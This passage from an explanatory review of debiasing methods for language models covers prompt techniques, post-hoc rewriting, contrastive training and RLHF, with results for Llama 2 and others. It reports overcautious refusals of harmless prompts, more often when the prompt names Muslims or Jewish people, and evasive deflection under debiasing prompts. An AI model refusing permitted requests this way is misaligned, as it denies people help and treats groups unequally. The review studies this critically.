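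Raj and colleagues turned each of their five techniques from psychology into a three-step procedure for the model to follow. The examples below are responses to the statement "Women are too emotional to be good leaders".

| Technique | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Identify the stereotype, explain why it may be wrong and offer a fairer statement | Leadership depends on skill, experience and judgement |
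| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Think of someone who contradicts the stereotype and add details | Jacinda Ardern led New Zealand calmly through crises |
| Individuation | Look for facts about the person instead of the group | Angela Merkel was Germany's chancellor for 16 years |
| Perspective taking | Describe the situation from the point of view of the person affected | A leader's colleagues call her assertiveness emotional but praise it in men |
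| Positive contact | Recall a good experience with a member of the group | A woman led a team well under pressure |

A language model has never had a colleague, so positive contact requires it to invent the memory.

The team applied the techniques in three ways. They (1) put the instructions in the prompt, with or without a worked example, (2) had the model write an answer and then revise it using the instructions, or (3) trained the model on 500 examples of the techniques written by Llama-3.3-70B. They also combined training with each of the other two methods.

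On five benchmarks that test for stereotypes through sentence preferences and questions, revision alone and revision combined with training had the two best average ranks for all three models tested. Training alone helped much less. Revision takes about twice as long as a single answer because the model has to run twice.

The regard test used the smallest of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model generated 100 continuations for each of the 60 regard templates, or 6,000 per condition. The team excluded the trained versions because their only regard results came from earlier training settings.

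| Condition | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Other | Change in negative (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10.70% | 41.02% | 45.52% | 2.77% | n/a |
| Instructions alone | 5.55% | 12.52% | 73.53% | 8.40% | −10.55 to −0.45 points |
| Instructions and example | 7.83% | 6.38% | 77.93% | 7.85% | −8.25 to +1.58 points |
| Revision | 10.30% | 17.03% | 65.50% | 7.17% | −5.65 to +3.92 points |

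*Figures from Raj and colleagues.*

Negative regard fell detectably only when the instructions were used alone, and the interval for that fall nearly reaches zero. The interval is about five times as wide as it would be if all 6,000 continuations were independent, probably because the effect varied greatly between prompts.

Positive regard rose by at least 20 points in every condition, mostly replacing neutral text. Revision shows this reverse of flattening most clearly, since it cut the neutral share by 24 points but left the negative share almost unchanged, at 10.3%.

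### Different effects on different prompts

The instructions had different effects on the two kinds of regard template. On the prompts about reputation, such as "was known for", negative regard fell from 20.9% to 6.6% and positive regard rose from 66.0% to 81.7%. If the mix of the remaining text had stayed the same as negative text declined, positive regard would have reached 77.9%. The decline in negative text could therefore account for about three quarters of the gain.

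On the prompts about work, the untreated model mostly named ordinary jobs, and only 0.5% of its continuations were negative, so there was almost no hostile text to remove. With the instructions, the positive share rose from 25.0% to 65.4%, but the negative share also rose, to 4.5%. In the other two conditions, the negative share rose to 5.2% with a worked example and 7.5% with revision. The instructions mention bias and stereotypes, which may have introduced those subjects into text that had been about carpentry or teaching.

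The results for individual groups also differ from the average. This table covers the prompts about reputation, with 500 continuations for each group and condition. The first number in each cell is the negative share and the second is the positive share:

| Group | Untreated | Instructions alone | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 34.2% / 62.0% | 1.0% / 95.2% | 8.0% / 75.0% |
| White | 11.8% / 71.4% | 9.0% / 81.0% | 12.8% / 66.0% |
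| Gay | 34.2% / 59.0% | 2.6% / 91.6% | 16.2% / 72.8% |
| Straight | 36.0% / 39.4% | 17.6% / 60.8% | 18.4% / 59.2% |
| Woman | 3.4% / 82.6% | 2.8% / 83.6% | 10.2% / 67.6% |
| Man | 6.0% / 81.6% | 6.8% / 78.0% | 13.0% / 64.2% |

*Figures from Raj and colleagues.*

With the instructions alone, the average gap in negative regard barely changed, from 8.93 to 9.00 points, but the gap between Black and White people reversed. Text about Black people went from being negative more often than text about White people, by 22.4 points, to being negative less often, by 8.0 points. The gap between gay and straight people grew from 1.8 to 15.0 points, because negative text almost disappeared for gay people but only halved for straight people. The average gap in positive regard, calculated from the table, widened from 10.0 to 16.9 points.

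Revision narrowed the gap in negative regard to 3.27 points, but partly by making text about some groups worse. Positive regard fell by 17 points for men and 15 for women, and their negative shares rose by about 7 points each. Positive regard also fell for white people. These declines occurred on the prompts about reputation and do not show in the overall table, where revision raised positive regard by 20 points.

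### Fairer treatment or a request for praise

Positive regard could have risen because the instructions led the model to rely less on stereotypes, or because they worked as a request to say something nice. The evidence supports the first explanation on some prompts and the second on others.

If the instructions were correcting stereotypes, they should have changed text most for the groups that the model portrayed worst, and they roughly did so on the prompts about reputation. Positive regard rose by about 33 points for Black and gay people and by 10 points for White people, and it fell slightly for men. The correction overshot, but it was strongest for the groups about which the model had written a lot of hostile text.

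The results for prompts about work suggest the opposite. Positive regard rose by 42 points for Black people and 43 for White people, and the largest increases were for straight people and men, at 46 and 45 points. The untreated text about men's jobs had been 91.6% neutral and almost never negative. Such large increases for every group look more like general praise than the removal of a stereotype.

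The sample texts fit that reading. The untreated model wrote that a Black person earned money by taking part in a social media challenge. With the instructions, it described the Black person as "an accomplished scientist and a successful entrepreneur". A woman who villagers thought was a witch became a brilliant composer of symphonies. These people are fictional, so the praise isn't false, but a model with the same tendency might invent achievements for real people, as Synthetic Debiasing did.

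Some of the replaced text wasn't hostile. For example, the classifier labelled a sentence negative because it said the community regarded a gay person as "marginalized". The treated version described "an intelligent and talented artist" and left out the mistreatment. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models portray disabled people, calls it "overcompensation" when a model exaggerates positive description to avoid negative bias, and warns that such portrayals can mask inequity.

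The wording of the instructions makes praise likely. The prompts for counter-stereotypical imaging and positive contact call for an admirable person or a pleasant experience, and the worked example for imaging features a successful chief executive. When the team added worked examples, positive regard rose by another 4 points, but negative regard rose too. The regard results pool all five techniques, so they don't show whether imaging and positive contact produced most of the praise. Individuation prompts request evidence about a person, so a similar rise from individuation alone would be harder to attribute to the wording.

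Another way to separate the explanations is to test the same model on a task where praise doesn't help. In WinoBias, a model has to work out which person a pronoun refers to, in sentences where the answer either fits or contradicts a gender stereotype about jobs. The gap between the two kinds of sentence was 27.7 points for untreated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 27.8 with the instructions alone and 12.0 with revision. Revision had produced no detectable fall in negative regard and had raised positive regard less than the instructions alone, so more praise did not go with less reliance on stereotypes.

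This comparison is limited because the team's scoring method may have been insensitive to instructions. The instructions left the WinoBias gap almost unchanged on all three models, with or without a worked example. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that the rise in positive regard reflects a deeper change. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's processing changed or only its output on the benchmarks.

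The same instructions made the model evasive on a different writing task, HONEST, which tests whether a model completes sentence openings with something hurtful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated 50 completions from each condition. With the instructions alone, average harm fell from 0.96 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 6, but refusal or deflection rose from 0.10 to 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. A score for respectful, specific detail fell from 1.66 to 0.50. An audit found that 98% of the outputs contained the labelled steps of a technique, so the model was mostly analysing stereotypes instead of finishing the sentence. Training alone reduced harm only to 0.76, but deflection stayed at 0.10 and the text kept nearly all its detail.

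Other researchers have found similar problems with debiasing prompts. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often gave evasive answers, which standard metrics often missed, and that results varied between settings. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several debiasing prompts and found that none consistently stopped a model's existing biases from carrying over into its answers.

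Two extra conditions would help to show whether the gain in positive regard is mostly praise. The first would replace the psychological techniques with a plain request to write something complimentary. The second would keep the techniques but use prompts that name no group, such as "The person earned money by". The gain would be mostly praise if the plain request raised positive regard as much as the techniques did, or if the person in the second condition also became a scientist and entrepreneur.

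## Rewriting biased text after it is generated

In post-hoc rewriting, a developer checks the model's output and asks for a new version if it looks biased. Instructions and compliments in a prompt, by contrast, take effect before the model writes anything. Rewriting needs no access to the model's parameters or word probabilities, so it works with commercial models. Comparing the two versions should also make any loss of favourable description easy to spot.

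Raj and colleagues used general instructions when they had a model revise its answers. Ebrahimi, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a more targeted method in *AXOLOTL*, where the model is given the word that seems to be causing the problem and the word to move towards.

### From "Manpower" to "Equality"

AXOLOTL uses a separate model, called an embedder, to turn each text or word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The method has four steps:

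1. Compare the model's response with each group's vector. If the highest similarity reaches a set threshold, the response leans towards that group.
2. Compare the response with a list of unpleasant words for that group. If the closest word also reaches the threshold, treat the response as biased.
3. Calculate a "repair vector" and find the pleasant word closest to it.
4. Ask the model to rewrite the response, naming both words.

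In one example, a model has to choose "he", "she" or "they" for a chief executive who went to the tailor for a new suit, and it chooses "he". AXOLOTL detects a bias towards men, matches the sentence to the unpleasant word "Manpower" and selects "Equality" as the remedy. Ebrahimi and colleagues show the resulting prompt in their slides for a December 2024 conference. It describes the model's output as appearing biased toward "Manpower" and requests an answer "that is more 'Equality'". The model then changes "he" to "they".

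The repair vector is meant to cancel the unpleasant part of the response. If the vectors for the response and the unpleasant word both have length 1, the formula is:

direction = similarity × unpleasant word − response

repair vector = direction (rescaled to length 1) − response

Suppose the unpleasant word is (1, 0) and the response is (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.6. The direction is (0, −0.8), or (0, −1) after rescaling, and the repair vector is (−0.6, −1.8). Adding it to the response gives (0, −1), whose similarity to the unpleasant word is 0.

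But the second number has changed from 0.8 to −1, so the formula has also reversed the rest of the response's meaning. Swapping the signs in the first line would give (0, 1), which removes the unpleasant part and keeps the rest. The signs may only be a misprint, but if the software uses the formula as printed, it will tend to select pleasant words that have little to do with the original text.

### Sentiment rose while regard fell

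Ebrahimi and colleagues tested AXOLOTL on BOLD with GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They measured toxicity, sentiment and regard before and after rewriting:

| Model and prompts | Change in toxicity | Positive sentiment | Positive regard | Negative regard | Loss per removal (regard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, gender | −30.0% | 40.1% → 44.2% | 82.8% → 67.6% | 5.6% → 2.8% | 5.4 |
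| Llama-2-70B, race | −10.5% | 41.0% → 46.3% | 83.2% → 69.4% | 5.8% → 4.1% | 8.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, gender | −31.3% | 56.7% → 70.3% | 66.4% → 54.7% | 2.2% → 1.6% | 19.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, race | −1.5% | 53.7% → 62.7% | 65.8% → 60.1% | 1.9% → 2.0% | n/a |
| Llama-2-7B, gender | −17.2% | 33.6% → 37.4% | 62.7% → 59.2% | 4.2% → 3.2% | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, race | −6.8% | 30.3% → 34.8% | 70.0% → 65.4% | 4.7% → 3.9% | 5.8 |
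| GPT-3.5, gender | −7.4% | 74.7% → 76.9% | 90.6% → 91.5% | 2.6% → 2.4% | −4.5 |
| GPT-3.5, race | −2.1% | 61.8% → 63.0% | 87.3% → 87.9% | 3.8% → 3.5% | −2.0 |

*Figures from Ebrahimi and colleagues. The last column is a calculation.*

AXOLOTL raised positive sentiment but lowered positive regard in the output of every Llama model. For each text with negative regard that it removed, Llama-2-70B lost about five texts with positive regard on the gender prompts and about eight on the race prompts. On the gender prompts, the model also gained about eight texts with positive sentiment for each one with negative sentiment removed. A reader who saw only the sentiment scores would conclude that the model had become warmer about men and women.

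The fall of 15.2 points is too large to be sampling error. Even if Ebrahimi and colleagues had used only 500 of BOLD's gender prompts, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about five points. The ratio of 19.5 for Llama-2-13B is much less reliable, because the negative share fell by only 0.6 points. The ratios for GPT-3.5 are less reliable for the same reason.

Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the changes in positive regard as minimal, which fits GPT-3.5 but not Llama-2-70B. They also state that half of Llama-2-70B's negative texts about gender became positive. The negative share did halve, but the shares don't show which label those texts received. If they had all become positive, 18% of all the texts would have had to move out of the positive category to produce the final positive share.

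Sentiment and regard can differ like this because text about actors often shows high standing without emotive words. Before rewriting, at least 42.7% of Llama-2-70B's texts about gender had positive regard but not positive sentiment. An invented example is "She is an actress known for leading roles in three major films". A rewrite such as "She worked on happy film sets where everyone was equal" has more pleasant words but less information about her achievements.

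### Rewriting text that had no problem

The positive share fell, so AXOLOTL must have rewritten some texts that were already favourable. Of every 100 texts Llama-2-70B wrote about gender, AXOLOTL must have rewritten at least 15 favourable ones, although fewer than six were negative. The tailor sentence suggests how this happens. It isn't hostile to anyone, but it is close enough to a word on the unpleasant list to trigger a rewrite.

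Selecting texts by regard avoids this problem, at least in training data. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took web sentences that mention social groups and discarded negative ones until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The probability of finding "terrorist" in a sentence about Arab people fell to 46% of its previous value, while "generosity" and "hospitality" became slightly more likely. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, so the effect on generated text is unknown.

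### Why GPT-3.5 kept its positive regard

GPT-3.5 may have been better at replacing a problematic phrase while preserving the rest. But among the Llama models, the larger ones lost more positive regard on gender prompts, with drops of 3.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 11.7 for the 13-billion one and 15.2 for the 70-billion one. GPT-3.5 also had little negative text to correct, but Llama-2-13B had even less and still lost favourable text.

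None of GPT-3.5's sentiment or regard shares moved by more than 2.2 points, perhaps because its text hardly changed. AXOLOTL may have flagged fewer of GPT-3.5's texts, or the model may have made lighter edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report how many texts AXOLOTL rewrote for each model.

Another possibility is that the Llama models removed the person or group from the text. On WinoBias, AXOLOTL raised the share of gender-neutral answers from 29.3% to 86.9% for Llama-2-70B. But it also raised GPT-3.5's share from 41.8% to 85.6%, so a switch to neutral pronouns doesn't explain why only the Llama models lost positive regard. The conference slides show the same shift on an open-ended version of the test, where neutral answers rose from 28.7% to 64.8% for Llama-3-70B and from 52.1% to 77.3% for GPT-3.5. On BOLD, the Llama 2 models might also have replaced descriptions of a person with pleasant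 generalities. That would explain why sentiment rose as regard fell, and researchers could test it by counting how many rewrites still describe the person in the prompt.

The regard classifier may also have made mistakes. Udagawa and colleagues point out that the standard classifier was trained only on template sentences, which makes it hard to apply to realistic text. People often disagreed about the 200 chatbot replies that Sheng and colleagues used to check the classifier. Their average agreement was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

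Random classifier errors would affect the texts before and after rewriting about equally, so they can't easily explain a fall in all six Llama comparisons. To produce that fall, the classifier would have to misjudge the rewritten style in particular, for instance by labelling unfamiliar sentence structures neutral. Human ratings of a few hundred pairs of texts would show whether it does.

### Checking whether the meaning survives

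Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024), in *MBIAS*, trained a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to turn biased text into harmless text, and judged the rewrites by how much of the original meaning remained. They took about 8,500 examples from news and social media, had GPT-4 rewrite each one, and had 12 volunteers check and correct the results.

GPT-4 also measured the share of biased and toxic texts in the trained model's output and scored retained content in three ways. Knowledge retention is the share of rewrites that lose no information, faithfulness is the share of claims in the rewrite that match the original, and relevance is the share of statements that are relevant to the original.

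| Text | Biased | Toxic | Knowledge retention | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2% | 40.1% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Rewrites checked by volunteers | 17.4% | 14.5% | 82.4% | 77.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral with two examples in the prompt | 6.6% | 4.5% | 82.3% | 79.6% | 88.3% |
| MBIAS | 9.5% | 8.7% | 88.5% | 82.5% | 84.0% |

*Figures from Raza and colleagues.*

Training MBIAS improved its knowledge retention and faithfulness, but the untrained model removed more bias and toxicity with two examples in its prompt. GPT-4, the judge, also rated the volunteers' rewrites as toxic more often than either model's output, although MBIAS was trained on similar rewrites. GPT-4's criteria for toxicity may therefore have differed from the volunteers'.

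Raza and colleagues did not measure sentiment or regard, and their faithfulness score can stay the same when a rewrite removes praise. If "an admired surgeon saved four lives" becomes "a surgeon saved four lives", every claim in the rewrite still matches the original, so faithfulness is 100%. Knowledge retention could drop, but only if the judge counts "admired" as information.

Human evaluators can also give high content-retention scores to rewrites that completely change how a text portrays a group. MBIAS turned "Women just aren't good at science" into a sentence about the challenges women may face in science and their significant contributions to it. Three evaluators gave this rewrite an average of 4.9 out of 5 for content retention. It keeps the topic but contradicts the claim, which is presumably what the evaluators wanted.

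### Praise that the instructions remove

Some rewriting guidelines deliberately neutralise favourable statements. The guide for the MBIAS volunteers includes the sentence "Only women are good at multitasking; men just cannot handle it" and recommends revising it to say that multitasking abilities vary among individuals regardless of gender. This revision removes both the insult to men and the compliment to women.

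*Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias, explicitly instructs the model to rewrite positive stereotypes to say that the trait or role depends on individual qualities instead of gender. Praise for individuals can remain, since another prompt tells the model to keep an example text about a female engineer who leads on the basis of evidence. A measure of regard that combined positive stereotypes with praise for individuals would count the removal of the stereotypes as a loss of favourable text.

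*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) separately tests whether a rewriting tool preserves harmless text. The tool marks biased phrases, explains the problem and suggests a neutral version. The test used 175 biased and 175 unbiased news samples, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The larger of the tool's two models detected 71% of the biased words and scored 4.44 out of 5 for avoiding needless edits to unbiased text. The smaller one detected 85% but scored 3.97, so the model that found more bias also did more unnecessary rewriting. The same kind of error seems to have removed favourable text in AXOLOTL.

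Radwan and colleagues compared wording with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original word sequence the rewrite preserves, but did not measure sentiment, regard or toxicity. The larger model scored 0.72 and the smaller one 0.71. Changing a single adjective would barely affect the score, even if it were the only favourable word in the text.

### Learning from good and bad summaries

A model can also learn to remove toxicity while summarising text. In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise Reddit posts without repeating their toxic language. This is different from correcting a finished draft, but in both cases it matters what the model keeps from the original.

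For each post, the team collected good and bad summaries. They made extra good ones by translating a summary into German, French or Spanish and back. The bad ones included toxic versions, versions with the wrong names or numbers, and text that a weak model had written with low confidence. Training then combined two losses:

total loss = prediction loss + 4 × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is lower when the representations of two good summaries are more similar to each other than to those of bad summaries. If a good summary has a similarity of 0.9 to another good one and 0.1 to a single bad one, the loss is −ln(e^0.9 ÷ (e^0.9 + e^0.1)) = 0.37. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The team multiplied the loss by 1.5 when a batch of examples contained toxic text.

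They measured toxicity with an automatic classifier and used a second classifier to score how accurately each summary preserved the key information in the post. This table compares their method with training on gender-swapped text:

| Model and method | Toxicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 0.048 | 0.118 |
| with gender-swapped text | 0.007 | 0.061 |
| with contrastive learning | 0.041 | 0.136 |
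| Phi-2, untreated | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| with gender-swapped text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| with contrastive learning | 0.053 | 0.239 |
| Llama-2-7B, untreated | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| with gender-swapped text | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| with contrastive learning | 0.068 | 0.325 |

*Figures from Korkmaz and colleagues.*

Contrastive learning was the only method that improved both toxicity and faithfulness on all three models, but it lowered toxicity by just 15% to 21%. Gender-swapped text lowered toxicity by 73% to 85% but made the summaries less faithful. Part of contrastive learning's gain in faithfulness may come simply from training on summarization, which the untreated models did not have.

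Korkmaz and colleagues did not measure sentiment or regard either, and nothing in their method specifically protects praise. The contrastive loss compares representations only at named entities, such as people and places, so it affects an adjective like "generous" indirectly at most. They count a summary as good if it is accurate, whether or not it is favourable. One of their bad summaries calls a wrestler "a great guy", although the post is a complaint that he took a child's money and never delivered the promised games console.

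### Edits that improve one measure and worsen another

As with AXOLOTL, rewriting improved one measure and worsened another in a study of climate change messages. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) examined messages that language models had written for men and women or for different age groups. One set of edits aimed to make each pair of messages equally persuasive, according to an index based on words that express agency, certainty and commands.

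Simple word substitutions cut the average gap in this index between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309. But two language models not used in the editing rated the messages as more different than before. Their average ratings of differences in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by 0.053 and 0.063. These ratings measure only the differences between messages, not their overall warmth.

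Islam also tested a method that accepts an edit only if a separate judge finds that it makes the two messages more alike. The method slightly reduced the independently rated differences, by about 0.02 points for gender. It changed 36.7% of the gender pairs, and automatic checks flagged a possible change of meaning in about two thirds of those. The checks can raise false alarms, but some of the flagged changes were real. One accepted rewrite addressed a different age group from the original and altered an important recommendation.

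## Preference training and unlearning

Developers of chat models train them on people's judgements of their answers, which changes what the models tend to write rather than rewriting each piece of text. In the best-documented case, Meta's Llama 2, this training almost eliminated toxic text and raised average sentiment about nearly every group. But the trained models also refused many harmless requests, especially about people with names common in some minorities, and these refusals contained neither abuse nor praise.

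### From raters' choices to warmer text

A base model has learned only to continue text. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) turned one into a chat model, first by training it on example answers written by people. Annotators then compared pairs of the model's answers and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train two reward models that predict how highly a person would rate an answer, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Finally, they trained the chat model to write answers that the reward models scored highly, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

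The training objective usually also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. For a fixed reward, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

A smaller β lets the reward change the model more. This table applies the formula to the earlier example of three phrases, with β = 1 and made-up rewards:

| | Hostile | Neutral | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
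| Before training | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Rewards of −2, 0 and 0 | 3.3% | 60.5% | 36.3% |
| Rewards of −2, 0 and 1 | 2.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% |

In the second row, raters dislike hostility but have no preference between the other two phrases, so both grow in proportion. In the third row, they also prefer the favourable phrase, and its share doubles.

Raters could produce the second kind of reward without wanting praise for any social group. If they tend to choose polite, supportive answers, the reward model may learn to favour a warm tone in general, and the chat model may then use that tone when writing about people. The Llama 2 results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the training changed many things at once.

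### Llama 2 before and after training

Touvron and colleagues measured toxicity with ToxiGen prompts, which mention 13 minority groups. The largest base model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote toxic text in response to 32.9% of the prompts about Mexicans, 31.1% about women, 30.6% about Jewish people and 16.9% about Chinese people. The chat version did so for 0.16% of the prompts about women and none of those about the other 12 groups.

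They measured sentiment separately, on BOLD prompts, using VADER's scale from −1 to 1. These are the averages for the same model:

| Group | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 0.42 | 0.51 | +0.09 |
| African American | 0.34 | 0.43 | +0.09 |
| European American | 0.28 | 0.40 | +0.12 |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Male actors | 0.28 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
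| Actresses | 0.44 | 0.49 | +0.05 |
| Judaism | 0.42 | 0.47 | +0.05 |
| Christianity | 0.29 | 0.52 | +0.23 |
| Islam | 0.34 | 0.50 | +0.16 |
| Buddhism | 0.37 | 0.55 | +0.18 |
| Sikhism | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

*Figures from Touvron and colleagues. The last column is a calculation.*

Sentiment also rose for all 18 groups of professions. Text about Hispanic and Latino Americans, the exception in the table, also became slightly less positive in the 34-billion-parameter model.

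The loss of negative text probably doesn't explain the whole increase in average sentiment. In the original BOLD experiments, 7.5% of texts about European Americans had negative sentiment. If base Llama 2 produced a similar share, making all of those texts neutral would add at most 0.075 to the average, which rose by 0.12. The same calculation gives at most 0.08 for African Americans and 0.05 for Asian Americans, and both averages rose by 0.09. Mildly negative texts that counted as neutral could add a little more, but the positive part of the score still seems to have grown.

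Length could also have inflated the scores. VADER adds up the ratings of the emotive words in a text, then converts the sum x to x ÷ √(x² + 15). A sum of 2 gives a score of 0.46, while a text twice as long in the same tone has a sum of 4 and scores 0.72. If the chat models wrote longer continuations, their average would have risen without any change in tone.

Some of the increase in sentiment was indiscriminate. Average sentiment about fascism rose from −0.10 to −0.01 in the largest model and from −0.17 to 0.16 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

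### Higher levels and uneven gaps

If training had raised every group's average by the same amount, the gaps would have stayed the same. This table shows the gaps before and after training for all four model sizes. For race and religion, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

| Gap in average sentiment | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial groups | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.17 → 0.13 | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.24 → 0.11 |
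| Actors and actresses | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.16 → 0.05 |
| Five religions | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.31 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.08 |
| Left-wing and right-wing | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.21 → 0.14 | 0.04 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.22 |

*Calculated from Touvron and colleagues' averages. B stands for billion parameters.*

The gender gap narrowed at every size because sentiment rose more for male actors, who had started lower. The racial gap also narrowed at every size, though only slightly in the smallest model. In the largest model, almost all of the narrowing came from the rise in sentiment for European Americans. If the score for Hispanic and Latino Americans had stayed at 0.52, the gap would still have shrunk to 0.12. By contrast, KLAAD narrowed the racial gap by lowering every score.

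For religion, the gap almost doubled in two of the four models, and in both, text about Islam had the highest average after training. BOLD has only about 600 prompts for these five religions, so some of the variation is probably noise. The gap between left-wing and right-wing politics widened in three models because text about the right became positive faster than text about the left.

### Whether other chat models became warmer

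In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked models to complete sentences such as "The Atheist man was very". After RLHF, the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the team found it hard to say whether the bias between groups had changed.

The sentiment classifier was part of the difficulty, as it gave a score near zero to a continuation about an atheist who based his ethics on reason and observation. In a separate test, the RLHF models' gender associations correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language models, so a model's tone can become warmer while its stereotypes remain.

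*Code Llama* (2023), which describes Meta's programming models, reports the same pattern as Llama 2. After fine-tuning, toxicity on ToxiGen was effectively zero and sentiment on BOLD was more positive.

The pattern does not hold for every model trained to follow instructions. Touvron and colleagues also tested Falcon-instruct and MPT-instruct, from other developers, alongside their base versions. Toxicity fell for all 13 ToxiGen groups with Falcon-instruct and for 12 of them with MPT-instruct. But average sentiment about professions rose in 17 of 18 categories for Falcon and fell in 17 of 18 for MPT. For film and television workers, for example, the average rose from 0.35 to 0.48 with Falcon and fell from 0.35 to 0.27 with MPT. Text can become either more or less positive with similar reductions in toxicity, presumably depending on the training examples.

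ChatGPT's average sentiment scores were between 0.53 and 0.84 for professions but only 0.15 to 0.19 for racial groups, and its scores for racial groups were well below those of every Llama 2 model. Its toxicity was below 0.7% for every ToxiGen group. OpenAI has not released the base model for comparison, so these figures don't show whether training made the text about race more neutral.

### When the model declines to answer

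Preference training can also remove favourable text by teaching the model to refuse. Suppose the base model in the toy example refuses 1% of the time, with that 1% taken from the neutral phrase, and raters give refusals a reward of 4. With the other rewards at −2, 0 and 1, the trained model would refuse 29% of the time and produce favourable text 43% of the time, compared with 61% without the refusals.

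Bai and colleagues explain that refusing is easy to learn because a model can score well on prompts meant to provoke harm just by recognising them and replying with something like "I can't answer that." Their crowdworkers had also chosen the more harmful answer in each pair, to explore the model's weaknesses. The data therefore showed the model what to avoid but included few thoughtful replies. The team partly corrected the problem by using more prompts that tested helpfulness.

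A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. When Touvron and colleagues added more safety data to Llama 2's training, the rate of false refusals rose but stayed at or below 0.05% on ordinary prompts. On 210 harmless prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate ranged from 15% to 27%.

For some groups, an ordinary name in a harmless prompt was enough to change how the models responded. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) turned the stereotypes in ToxiGen into harmless sentence openings and added names common in different groups. They ran each of the 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models: three Llama 2 chat models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1, an earlier model with less safety training. Two people labelled each of the 21,504 outputs, and a third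 settled disagreements.

| Type of output | Llama 1 | Chat, 7B | Chat, 13B | Chat, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | 91% | 74% | 75% | 55% |
| Refusal | 0% | 19% | 17% | 35% |
| Refusal with a harmful explanation | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Harmful answer | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Figures from Chehbouni and colleagues. The last three columns are the Llama 2 chat models. Partial and failed answers are left out.*

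Counting both kinds of refusal, the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused 31% of prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White American names. The largest refused 50% and 32%, respectively. When asked to complete a sentence about Mohammed signing up his children for something, the largest model said it could not suggest activities that might promote violence. When the name was John, it chose a "fun art class".

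The reply about Mohammed associates him with violence, but it is politely worded. A toxicity classifier like the one Meta used for Llama 2 rated none of the outputs as toxic. Sentiment scores could be even more misleading, because these refusals usually contain positive words such as "respect", "inclusion" and "empathy".

Refusals can also hide a gap in favourable text. Suppose a model refuses 31% of prompts about one group and 2% of prompts about another, and 40% of its answers about each group are favourable. Favourable text then makes up 27.6% of all replies about the first group and 39.2% about the second, but a researcher who discarded refusals would report 40% for both. A full report therefore needs to count refusals as a fourth category, alongside positive, neutral and negative text.

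### Refusals in later models

Refusals of harmless prompts later became rarer in some models. Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 chat models with downloadable weights in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). Llama-2-7B refused 8.9% of BOLD's prompts, Llama-3-8B 2.8%, Llama-3.1-8B 0.5% and Llama-3.3-70B 0.01%. Two DeepSeek models refused none.

The first of these figures can be used to estimate how much refusals could have raised the Llama 2 sentiment scores. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter chat model also refused 8.9% of prompts in Meta's test, and every refusal had the maximum sentiment score of 1. If those prompts would otherwise have led to typical text, scoring about 0.33, the refusals would have raised the average by 0.06. The model's scores for race and gender actually rose by between 0.06 and 0.19, so in most cases refusals could explain only part of the rise.

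Models still refused some harmless prompts that were closer to sensitive subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one example, a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish and loving "my people", and Llama-3-8B declined to respond because its reply might seem discriminatory.

Across the models in the audit, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving harmful answers. On a test of borderline requests, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless ones and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the toxic ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% and gave harmful answers to 0.3%. A model can therefore give few harmful answers without often refusing harmless requests. The audit's newest models date from early 2025, and it includes no closed models such as Claude or GPT.

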